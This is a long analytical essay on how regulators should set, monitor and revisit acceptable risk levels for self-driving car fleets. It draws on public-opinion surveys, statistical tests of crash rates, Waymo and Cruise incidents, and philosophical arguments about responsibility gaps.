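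An independent assessor could examine the safety case before deployment and report to the regulator, which would make the decision. This would use the manufacturer's knowledge without relying on its judgment. The assessment would take time and money, and an assessor whom the manufacturer chose and paid might be reluctant to reject its safety case. The regulator could reduce that reluctance by appointing the assessor itself and charging the manufacturer.

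### What people accepted after discussing it

The British government has tested its proposed standard on members of the public. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in a large city (Leicester), a small city (Stirling) and a rural community (Acle, in Norfolk). Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They looked at casualty figures, questioned an expert and discussed driving scenarios.

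Before the workshops, 37.9% of 87 people surveyed thought that "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterward, 72.6% of the 84 participants did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8% to 16.7%.

The researchers showed participants a diagram that placed careful and competent drivers well above average ones, and participants accepted the "careful and competent" benchmark only once they understood it that way. The researchers then recommended criteria that would equate the benchmark with the very best drivers. The minister's draft principles, published three months later, describe it only as higher than average. Participants may therefore have accepted a stricter standard than the one the minister proposed.

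Participants also disagreed about how well people drive now. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When they discussed crash scenarios, participants rarely excused the driver and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. The minister's draft, by contrast, calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions.

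Participants agreed much more about who should check the cars. None suggested that private companies should set the standard, and many objected to companies "marking their own homework". When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 2 would trust none of the options. The workshops were too small to represent the country, but Traffic Technology Today reports similar views in a wider survey, in which over half of the British public wanted an independent regulator or government body to oversee safety and only 30% trusted manufacturers to assess themselves. The research company DG Cities worked on both the workshops and the survey, so their findings are not entirely independent.

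### How much safer people want the cars to be

When asked how safe a self-driving car must be, most people want it to be much safer than a human driver. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey by DG Cities, which asked a representative sample of 1,000 British people whether they would use self-driving cars at different levels of safety.

| Safety of the car, compared with a careful and competent driver | Would use it |
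|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The second row shows the minister's proposed minimum, so nearly two-thirds of respondents did not say they would use a car that only just met it. The same people underestimated the present danger, guessing on average that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the real number was 29,711. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles was almost twice as high if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as it was if they would make no difference.

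Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, analyzed answers from 1,745 Americans. About half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The others answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which cars go on sale in RAND's early-start scenario. At 75% and 90% safer, people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

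Shariff and colleagues also asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent. The median answer was 66%. People who thought they drove more safely than a given car were much less willing to ride in it, and this belief predicted their willingness better than age or sex did. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to correct people's inflated view of their own driving but found the bias hard to overcome.

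Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, estimated how much safer people want self-driving cars to be without asking them directly. In their survey of 499 people in China, one group rated how acceptable various risks of death would be with human drivers, and another rated the same risks with self-driving cars. The researchers then calculated the level of risk that a given share of each group would accept. The difference implied that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

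Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. For deaths, the average ratio was 5.5 there and 4.7 in the Chinese data. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, so respondents demanded less when the harm was less serious, at least in China. The British surveys of 2024 and 2025 support the finding that equal safety is not enough for most people, but they used different questions and so do not test the ratio.

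On its ready setting, the hypothetical fleet has three deaths a year, compared with five for average human drivers, so it is only 40% safer. A regulator who required it to be five times as safe as those drivers would allow one death a year.

### How far should these demands bind a regulator?

The Korean results show why a regulator cannot simply adopt people's stated limits. Half of the participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than 1 in 100,000 people a year. The actual rate was over eight times as high. A regulator who enforced that limit would have to ban most human driving as well, which presumably few participants would want. Under the method of reflective equilibrium, either the stated limit or the principle that such limits are binding has to change.

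Overconfidence is another reason for caution, though some people who claim to be safer drivers than average are right. If 90 drivers have half an accident each over some period and 10 reckless ones have 5.5 each, the average is one, so 90% of drivers are 50% safer than average. But for half of all drivers to be at least 66% safer, as respondents in the American study rated themselves, that half would have to cause no more than 17% of accidents. Shariff and colleagues also found inflated ratings when they asked people to rank themselves against other drivers, where no more than half can be above the midpoint.

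People's opinions of their own driving, even when accurate, matter more when they choose a ride than when a regulator sets a rule. An excellent driver has good reason to avoid an automated car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, and can keep driving instead. But that is no reason to stop a worse driver from using the car. For a pedestrian, the relevant comparison is between the automated car and whoever would otherwise be driving. A regulator should therefore give little weight to demands that come from people's confidence in their own driving.

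These demands still matter because they may predict how many people will use the cars. Suppose half of the expected riders avoid the invented fleet because it kills three people a year. It would then save one life a year instead of two. If a version that killed only two people attracted all of them, it would save three. A stricter standard could therefore save more lives by attracting more riders, if people behave as they say they will. A regulator can test this by tracking how many people use the first cars.

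Regulators should respond differently to distrust. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with either a human driver or a self-driving system, each as safe as the average driver. The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Overconfidence in their own driving is unlikely to be the main reason, because 207 of them had no driving experience. Scheer and Sonnberger argue that people who accept or refuse a technology are judging the organizations responsible for it. If people distrust a company's safety claims because nobody independent has checked them, the regulator should arrange an independent check before it considers a stricter numerical limit.

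Regulators should give more weight to people's demands about procedure and local conditions than to how many times safer than a human driver they want a car to be. People who overrate their own driving may set that number too high, but they can want an independent audit without making that mistake. Rural participants in the British workshops also pointed out that a car would have to recognize horses, deal with farm machinery and reverse along single-track lanes. A regulator who ignored them could approve a car for roads it could not handle.

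### What a decision record should contain

Whoever accepts a risk for others should publish the reasons before the vehicles go into service, so that people can challenge the decision and later judge it by what the body knew at the time. For the invented fleet on its ready setting, a defensible record would name the body responsible and contain at least the following:

- The estimated harm: three deaths a year over 500 million miles, with the range of uncertainty, compared with five for average human drivers and two for careful ones.
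- Who bears it: one pedestrian and two people in following cars, on average. The record would also state the risk to the most exposed people, such as the 10,000 on the busiest routes, who face 1.5 in 10,000 a year.
- The alternatives rejected, and why. Less ready braking would kill four people a year. A $1,000 sensor would prevent half a death a year at $20 million per death avoided. Waiting for a safer fleet would leave human drivers on the road in the meantime.
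- The evidence, including who produced it, who checked it, which affected groups the body consulted and what its critics said.
- A date for review, with the conditions that would bring it forward.

In its consultation on Britain's draft principles, the Department for Transport gives reasons for rejecting the alternatives and promises annual reports. But it does not estimate how many people the vehicles would kill or injure at the proposed standard, and it sets no date for reconsidering that standard. Of the 65 organizations that replied to the earlier call for evidence, 7 were developers or manufacturers and 11 were safety and road user groups, but none was a disability group. A decision record should report such an absence, because a body that hears nothing from a group cannot assume that the group agrees.

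The review date will have more effect if the permission expires that day unless the body renews it. Officials who are too busy to decide would then have to take the fleet off the road or explain why it should stay. Under the Motor Vehicle Modernization proposal, more vehicles would go on the road if officials delayed.

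## How can anyone tell whether harm stays within the accepted level?

At a review, the rule-setting body has to compare the harm that has occurred with the harm it accepted. Comparing deaths takes a very long time because even poor drivers rarely kill anyone. The body therefore has to rely on injuries and other more frequent events, and respond to some failures before they show up in any total.

### What a record without deaths proves

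Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a record is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or very nearly exp(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three, which also gave the three billion hours needed to confirm an aviation target. If the invented fleet went a year, or 500 million miles, without a death, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles. The body accepted exactly that rate for the ready setting, so even a year with no deaths would only just show that the fleet was within it.

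The best-known application of this rule is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance test cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

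All this effort would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. To show that they are better, a fleet needs roughly

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

miles, where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 limits the chance of announcing an improvement that does not exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, the answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred test cars. For cars that are 5% safer, it is 215 billion miles, because the required distance grows with the inverse square of the gap.

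Large improvements are much easier to show. For cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would take about 580 million miles of driving. That figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is small.

The human fatality rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 in 2022. Against that higher rate, a fleet would need 224 million miles without a death to pass the test, so it could pass sooner because people had started driving worse.

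### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Human drivers would cause three or four deaths over that distance at the national rates for 2013 and 2022.

National rates include rural roads and freeways, so a local figure is more useful. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo's cities from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Away from freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts as two involvements. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six involvements over the distance Waymo drove.

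Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in that study, but they had driven only about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and it does not publish a count. Koopman, quoted in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, expects that judging them will take a billion miles.

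The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes, and the ranges don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
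| Death | About 6 | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

The precision of a rate depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of miles. With x events, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x, so 182 injury crashes give a margin of ±15%. Three serious crashes give a very wide margin, but three is so far below the 58 expected that the reduction is still clear. Only six fatal crashes were expected, so Waymo would need to have had at most one to show an improvement with the same confidence.

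One unusual death can therefore change the conclusion. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo counts crashes in which its car made contact, regardless of fault, so this would be a fatal crash by its method. Human drivers' records include such crashes too, but also thousands of others, so a single unusual crash has little effect on the overall rate.

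Injury rates only partly predict death rates. Waymo points out that its software can't be drunk and doesn't speed. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Since Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a higher death rate on the same streets would be surprising. But injury statistics would not reveal in advance a rare software fault that killed many people at once.

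### How fair is the comparison with human drivers?

Human drivers do not report all their crashes to the police, while until 2025 federal rules required automated-vehicle companies to report even scrapes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

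Teoh and colleagues made no such assumption. They read company reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even including doubtful cases. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgment is subjective, but two quite different methods produced nearly the same result for injuries.

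They agree less about individual cities. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Underreporting explains only part of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is better for estimating how often people would crash on the same routes, but the estimate depends on how well its model captures the danger of each district. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

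#### Which human drivers?

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Britain and the UN want automated vehicles to match careful and competent drivers, but neither study tests whether they do. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's vehicles would have 64% fewer per mile than careful drivers.

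Newer cars explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's concern that better vehicles could hide a worse computer driver.

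Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Miller (2026) quotes a report by Impact NYC, which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller says the finding is wrong. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that reclassifying one or two could change the result considerably.

#### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

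A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at severe crashes (those with a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment). Someone was hurt in 66% of the severe crashes involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

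Putting fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving, and empty trips add traffic. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Rear-end crashes are the weakest part of Waymo's record. They account for 88 of its injury crashes, nearly half the total, and are only 48% less frequent than with human drivers, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. These results show no sign that false alarms make Waymo's cars more likely than others to be hit, but a regulator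 looking for avoidable injuries should start with rear-end crashes.

#### Roads, software and missing data

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways.

It also combines every version of the software. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. Over the next 10 million miles, the cars would have about 13 instead of 7. If the update had not changed the rate, a count that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and few people would notice. A regulator should therefore track each major version separately as well as the total. Boeing made a related mistake with the 737 MAX, which later had fatal crashes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says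 the company argued that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new airliner, where it worked differently.

The companies submit the crash reports themselves, and their descriptions can be misleading. Jang used a language model to extract information from the descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields on the same forms. The automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes according to the fields, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. Companies also redact many descriptions, some of them completely.

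A bigger gap is that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory monthly mileage reports by location, with supervised and driverless driving listed separately. Regulators need these reports to tell whether most fleets are keeping to an accepted rate.

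Crash data don't capture all harm. If an automated car blocks an ambulance, for example, a patient may die without any crash occurring. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies in July 2026 to fix such interference with emergency services. NHTSA also plans tests of how automated vehicles behave and hopes to finalize them before President Trump's term ends.

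### What should reopen a permission?

A fleet that exceeds its accepted rate needs a review, but counting deaths is a slow way to detect the excess. Suppose the body reviews the invented fleet whenever seven or more people die in a year. If the true average is still three, chance will cause an unnecessary review about once every 30 years. If a bad update doubles the average to six, the fleet will still have about a 60% chance of avoiding review that year. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms. Tracking injuries as well gives the body an earlier warning.

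The body should respond to a new kind of serious failure as soon as it occurs, without waiting for statistics. Its estimate covered only the failures that engineers had thought of, so one unexpected failure can show that it was incomplete. Repeated near misses deserve the same response. Kroll and colleagues argue that many famous disasters involved hazards that people in the organizations already knew about. For example, some engineers at NASA and its contractors knew that the *Challenger* space shuttle's seals were weak before it exploded in 1986.

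A cheap fix should prompt a review even when total harm is within the limit. The body accepted some deaths because it could not prevent them at reasonable cost. That reason no longer applies to any deaths that an inexpensive update can now prevent.

Concealment calls for a stronger response, because the body relies on the company's evidence for almost everything it knows about the fleet. If a company hides one crash, the body has reason to doubt the whole safety record and may have to suspend the fleet, even if its reported numbers look excellent.

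Harm can also become concentrated in one group while the total stays the same. If the invented fleet kills three people in a year and all are pedestrians, the total matches the accepted level. But if only one pedestrian death was expected, the chance of three or more was about 8%. That result justifies an investigation, but it isn't enough to conclude that the risk has shifted toward pedestrians.

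After a review, the body can require a software change, exclude certain streets or lower the fleet's speed limit instead of taking the cars off the road. Withdrawing permission would also do harm, because if human drivers took over the invented fleet's journeys for six months, one more person would die on average.

### Cruise in 2023

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had thrown her into its path. A regulator could not have judged from public data whether Cruise had exceeded an accepted crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but had no mileage data to calculate a rate.

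The crash still met several of the other conditions. Few people would have thought to test whether a car would pull over with a person trapped underneath, and Cruise could address that failure with software. The company recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change what they did after a collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In November 2024, the company admitted sending federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The crash alone might have justified restrictions until Cruise fixed the software, but a regulator that could not trust Cruise's reports had good reason to suspend the permits altogether.

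### Waymo, school buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. According to Claims Journal, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These failures barely affect the injury rate, since a car that passes a bus illegally usually hits nobody. But they endanger children, and they are avoidable, since human drivers are able to stop. The body should review such a pattern before a child is hurt.

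Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had failed to stop for buses. A company can carry out a recall of automated cars by updating the fleet's software, so the recall may not interrupt service. A regulator should therefore treat it as a promise to fix the failure and check afterward whether the cars stop for buses.

In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, opened an investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a tall vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

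If Waymo's account is right, the car did better after the child appeared than a careful driver would have. One minor injury would not exceed any plausible accepted rate, and a child emerging from behind a parked vehicle is a familiar hazard. The case for a review is that slowing down near schools has little downside. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². With the same braking over the same distance, a car that approached at just under 16 miles an hour would have stopped in time. A reviewer should therefore ask how fast the car ought to have been going before it saw the child. The school-bus failures make that question more urgent because they also endangered children.

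### California's freeway bar

By July 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service because some had driven through construction zones at speed. It later resumed freeway service. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

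The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11. The agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts this as the second halt of the year.

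The absence of injuries is a weak defense, and the DMV did not need to wait for a death before acting. Workers in a closure may be on foot and rely on traffic staying out, so a car that enters at freeway speed could kill several of them. The failure had also continued after Waymo tried to fix it, and no one could tell from its good record on surface streets how often its cars would enter closures on freeways.

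The DMV also limited its response by letting Waymo keep operating on city streets. The freeway ban still does harm if some passengers ride with more dangerous human drivers instead, though nobody can estimate that harm well without a freeway crash rate for Waymo. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

The DMV could ask Waymo to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand of the closures they encounter. By the rule of three, this would take about 3,000 varied and realistic encounters without an incursion. The ban also covers driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo would have to collect these encounters on closed courses, in simulation, outside California, or with a human ready to take over.

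## If the harm was foreseen and accepted, is anyone to blame?

Cruise clearly did wrong when it sent federal investigators a false report. Blaming anyone is much harder when harm stays within the accepted level and everyone involved has been careful.

Suppose the invented fleet is running on its ready setting when one of its cars mistakes a drifting plastic sheet for a person and brakes hard. The woman driving behind is sober, attentive and keeping a proper distance, but her car slides on ice she could not have seen, and the collision kills her. Investigators find no carelessness by anyone. The car's sensors were in good order, its engineers had followed good practice, and the operator had reported its data honestly. The regulator had examined the evidence and published its reasons before permitting the fleet. It had also predicted that false alarms would kill two people a year in following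 cars, and her death is one of the two it expected this year.

Her family might want someone to blame, meaning a person who did wrong and deserves anger or punishment. They might want an explanation from the people whose decisions put the car on the road. The duty to give one is called answerability, and it can exist even if nobody deserves blame. They might also hope that those people feel regret, and expect someone to repair the damage by paying for the loss and trying to prevent another. A person can owe the family one of these things without owing the others. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarizes a European Commission report on automated vehicles that makes similar distinctions. The report separates a culpability gap, with nobody to blame, from an accountability gap, with nobody to explain, and a compensation gap, with nobody to pay.

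### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and either foresaw it or should have.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do.
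3. They are therefore not to blame for harm that they could neither predict nor control.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, calls the two requirements in the first step the control condition and the epistemic condition. With ordinary machines, somebody can usually meet both. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, and they are responsible for the results as long as it behaves as described. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator has lost control and is no longer responsible. A learning machine changes with experience, so no manual can describe its behavior completely. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which is not realistic, or face a responsibility gap.

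Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) explain why Sparrow thinks nobody could stand trial for it. The designers built the aircraft to learn and choose for itself, so they did not control the choice. The commander gave it orders, but commanders are not responsible when a subordinate disobeys. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Since the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, Sparrow concluded that armies may not use such weapons.

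Sparrow's aircraft has reasons of its own and can reject its instructions, unlike a car that misreads a plastic sheet. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) stress in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow's argument did not apply to any military robot that existed at the time. Matthias's problem, that nobody can fully predict what the software will do, is more relevant to self-driving cars.

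Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's argument even for more advanced machines. Adults who let a learner driver take a car out alone are negligent, even if the learner is partly competent. Likewise, commanders who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow. This is a good reply where sending out the machine was negligent, but it does not settle the woman's case, in which the regulator and the operator took proper care.

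### What the regulator knew

The regulator predicted crashes of this kind and estimated how often they would happen, though nobody could have predicted this particular one. If false alarms cause an average of two deaths a year and the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one such death is about 86% in a year and more than 99.99% in five years. The regulator could also have reduced these deaths to one a year by having vehicles brake less readily, but pedestrian deaths would then have risen from one to three.

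If the average ride is five miles long, the fleet gives 100 million rides a year, and a false alarm kills someone in a following car on about one ride in 50 million. A passenger in the automated car can reasonably ignore a risk that small, but a regulator that permits all 100 million rides cannot, because it should expect about two such deaths a year.

Not knowing who will die does not excuse the regulator either. A man who throws bricks off a bridge onto a busy road without looking does not know whom he will hit or when, but he is plainly to blame if somebody dies. The regulator differs from him only if it had a good enough reason for what it did.

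The regulator therefore has to justify its decision. It can't be excused on the grounds that it could not have known what would happen, because it published a forecast of two deaths. It has to show that the decision was right even though it knew. Its justification is that the fleet kills three people a year on this setting and four on the other, while average human drivers would kill five. If those figures are sound and it was fair to impose the risk, the regulator is not to blame for the woman's death. If it had overlooked a cheap fix, it would be to blame, and its own forecast would be evidence against it.

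Engineers and regulators already reason this way about bridges. Simpson and Müller describe how a public authority sets a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a bridge must be, by weighing the bridge's cost against its value and the harm if it fails. Suppose rain expected once in 300 years brings the bridge down and kills people. Nobody is to blame for the deaths, because building a bridge strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

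Simpson and Müller's other example is mefloquine, a malaria drug. Suppose regulators accept that 1 patient in 1,000 will hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets that standard, because the standard concerns the rate among everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller hold that the company, even if it is not blameworthy, is still responsible for the hallucinations because it sells a product that it knows can cause serious harm. They conclude that engineered systems can cause harm for which no one is to blame but someone is still responsible.

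The paper also considers a legal standard that is lower than morality requires. If engineers build to that standard and have no reason to suspect it is too low, the public is plausibly responsible for any loss. In the fleet's case, if the operator complied with the rule, the inquiry would move to the body that wrote it.

Even when the total number of deaths is acceptable, someone can still be to blame for a particular death, as with the mechanic who ignored a broken sensor. The finding that no one was to blame in the woman's case came from investigating that crash, not from the total of three deaths.

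The regulator's knowledge also covers only the failures it foresaw. If hardly anyone had thought of a failure, such as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the regulator can say that it did not expect it, and the responsibility-gap argument is stronger. But the regulator knew that surprises were likely, so it could still be to blame if it had not looked for them properly or had let thousands of untried cars onto the road at once.

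### Does autonomy cause the gap?

In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) summarizes the philosopher Peter Königs's argument that responsibility gaps are a "philosophical mirage". For Königs, a gap exists only if a system's autonomy makes it impossible for anyone to be responsible for what it does. The harm must also happen without carelessness or malice, which he thinks is rare.

The woman's death meets the condition about carelessness but probably not the one about autonomy. A simple brake that has a fixed threshold and cannot learn would also give false alarms. If a regulator had permitted it for equally good reasons, nobody would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Nobody is to blame for the woman's death because nobody did wrong, and the car's autonomy has little to do with it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems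 need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

Da Silva replies that the feeling that somebody should account for a harm sometimes deserves a response, even if nobody is culpable under any theory of blame. There could also be nobody who owes an explanation, which is a separate gap from having nobody to blame. Da Silva proposes six conditions for when someone should fill a gap. The situation must threaten more than trivial harm, and it must be either unavoidable or worth permitting. It must be possible to address the harm, and doing so must serve one of the purposes of holding people responsible, such as apology or compensation. There must also be a reason to call on a particular person, and no other way to achieve the same result.

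By these conditions, the family's need for money does not require anyone to take responsibility, because an insurance fund could pay. Their need for an explanation probably does, since only the people who made the decisions can say why they made them.

### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, but they think a person of high military or political standing could volunteer. The volunteer would agree in advance to be responsible for whatever military robots did, even if nothing except this agreement connected that person with what the robots did. They call this blank check responsibility, and compare the connection to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people agree on it. The volunteer would gain the prestige of high office in exchange. Champagne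 and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and argue only that if an army deploys them, someone can accept responsibility for the results.

In a later paper, *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the proposal to all autonomous robots. They ask you to imagine a mob that blames you for killings by a robot you had nothing to do with. Then they change the story so that you switched the robot on, after promising in public to answer for anything terrible it did. The mob's anger now seems much fairer. They add that such a promise would deter people from switching on dangerous robots.

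Champagne and Tonkens argue that the volunteer is not a scapegoat, because the volunteer consents before anyone knows the outcome. A scapegoat is chosen after the harm, a person who is framed is chosen beforehand without consent, and a martyr volunteers after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens consider the blank check, in which someone volunteers beforehand, fairer than all of these.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) propose a similar commitment, which they call a moral gambit. Under it, people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon, knowing that it may behave unpredictably, accept moral responsibility for its unforeseen effects as well as its intended ones. Unlike a blank check, the gambit binds only people who played an important part in using the weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard also want an analysis of risks and benefits before each use, regular ethics audits, and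 a procedure for finding and correcting mistakes. They limit the gambit to non-lethal weapons, so it does not extend easily to a fleet of cars that the regulator expects to kill people.

Both proposals are meant to connect a person with harm that nobody predicted. The regulator is already connected to the woman's death, because it permitted the fleet based on a forecast that included deaths like hers. A blank check would matter for the regulator only if promising to accept blame could make a careful official blameworthy.

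### Can a promise make someone blameworthy?

According to Champagne and Tonkens, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that declaring oneself open to blame cannot make one blameworthy, because blame requires fault and the declaration does not create any. Blame does not fit a volunteer who did nothing wrong, whatever they promised. If the volunteer did do wrong, people could have blamed them without the promise.

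Champagne and Tonkens answer that the volunteer is indirectly at fault, since the robot would never have acted if nobody had vouched for it. This reply is weak. The volunteer's decision was necessary for the harm, but so was the dead woman's decision to drive that day. A decision can be necessary for a harm without being wrong, and in her case the decision to permit the fleet was not wrong.

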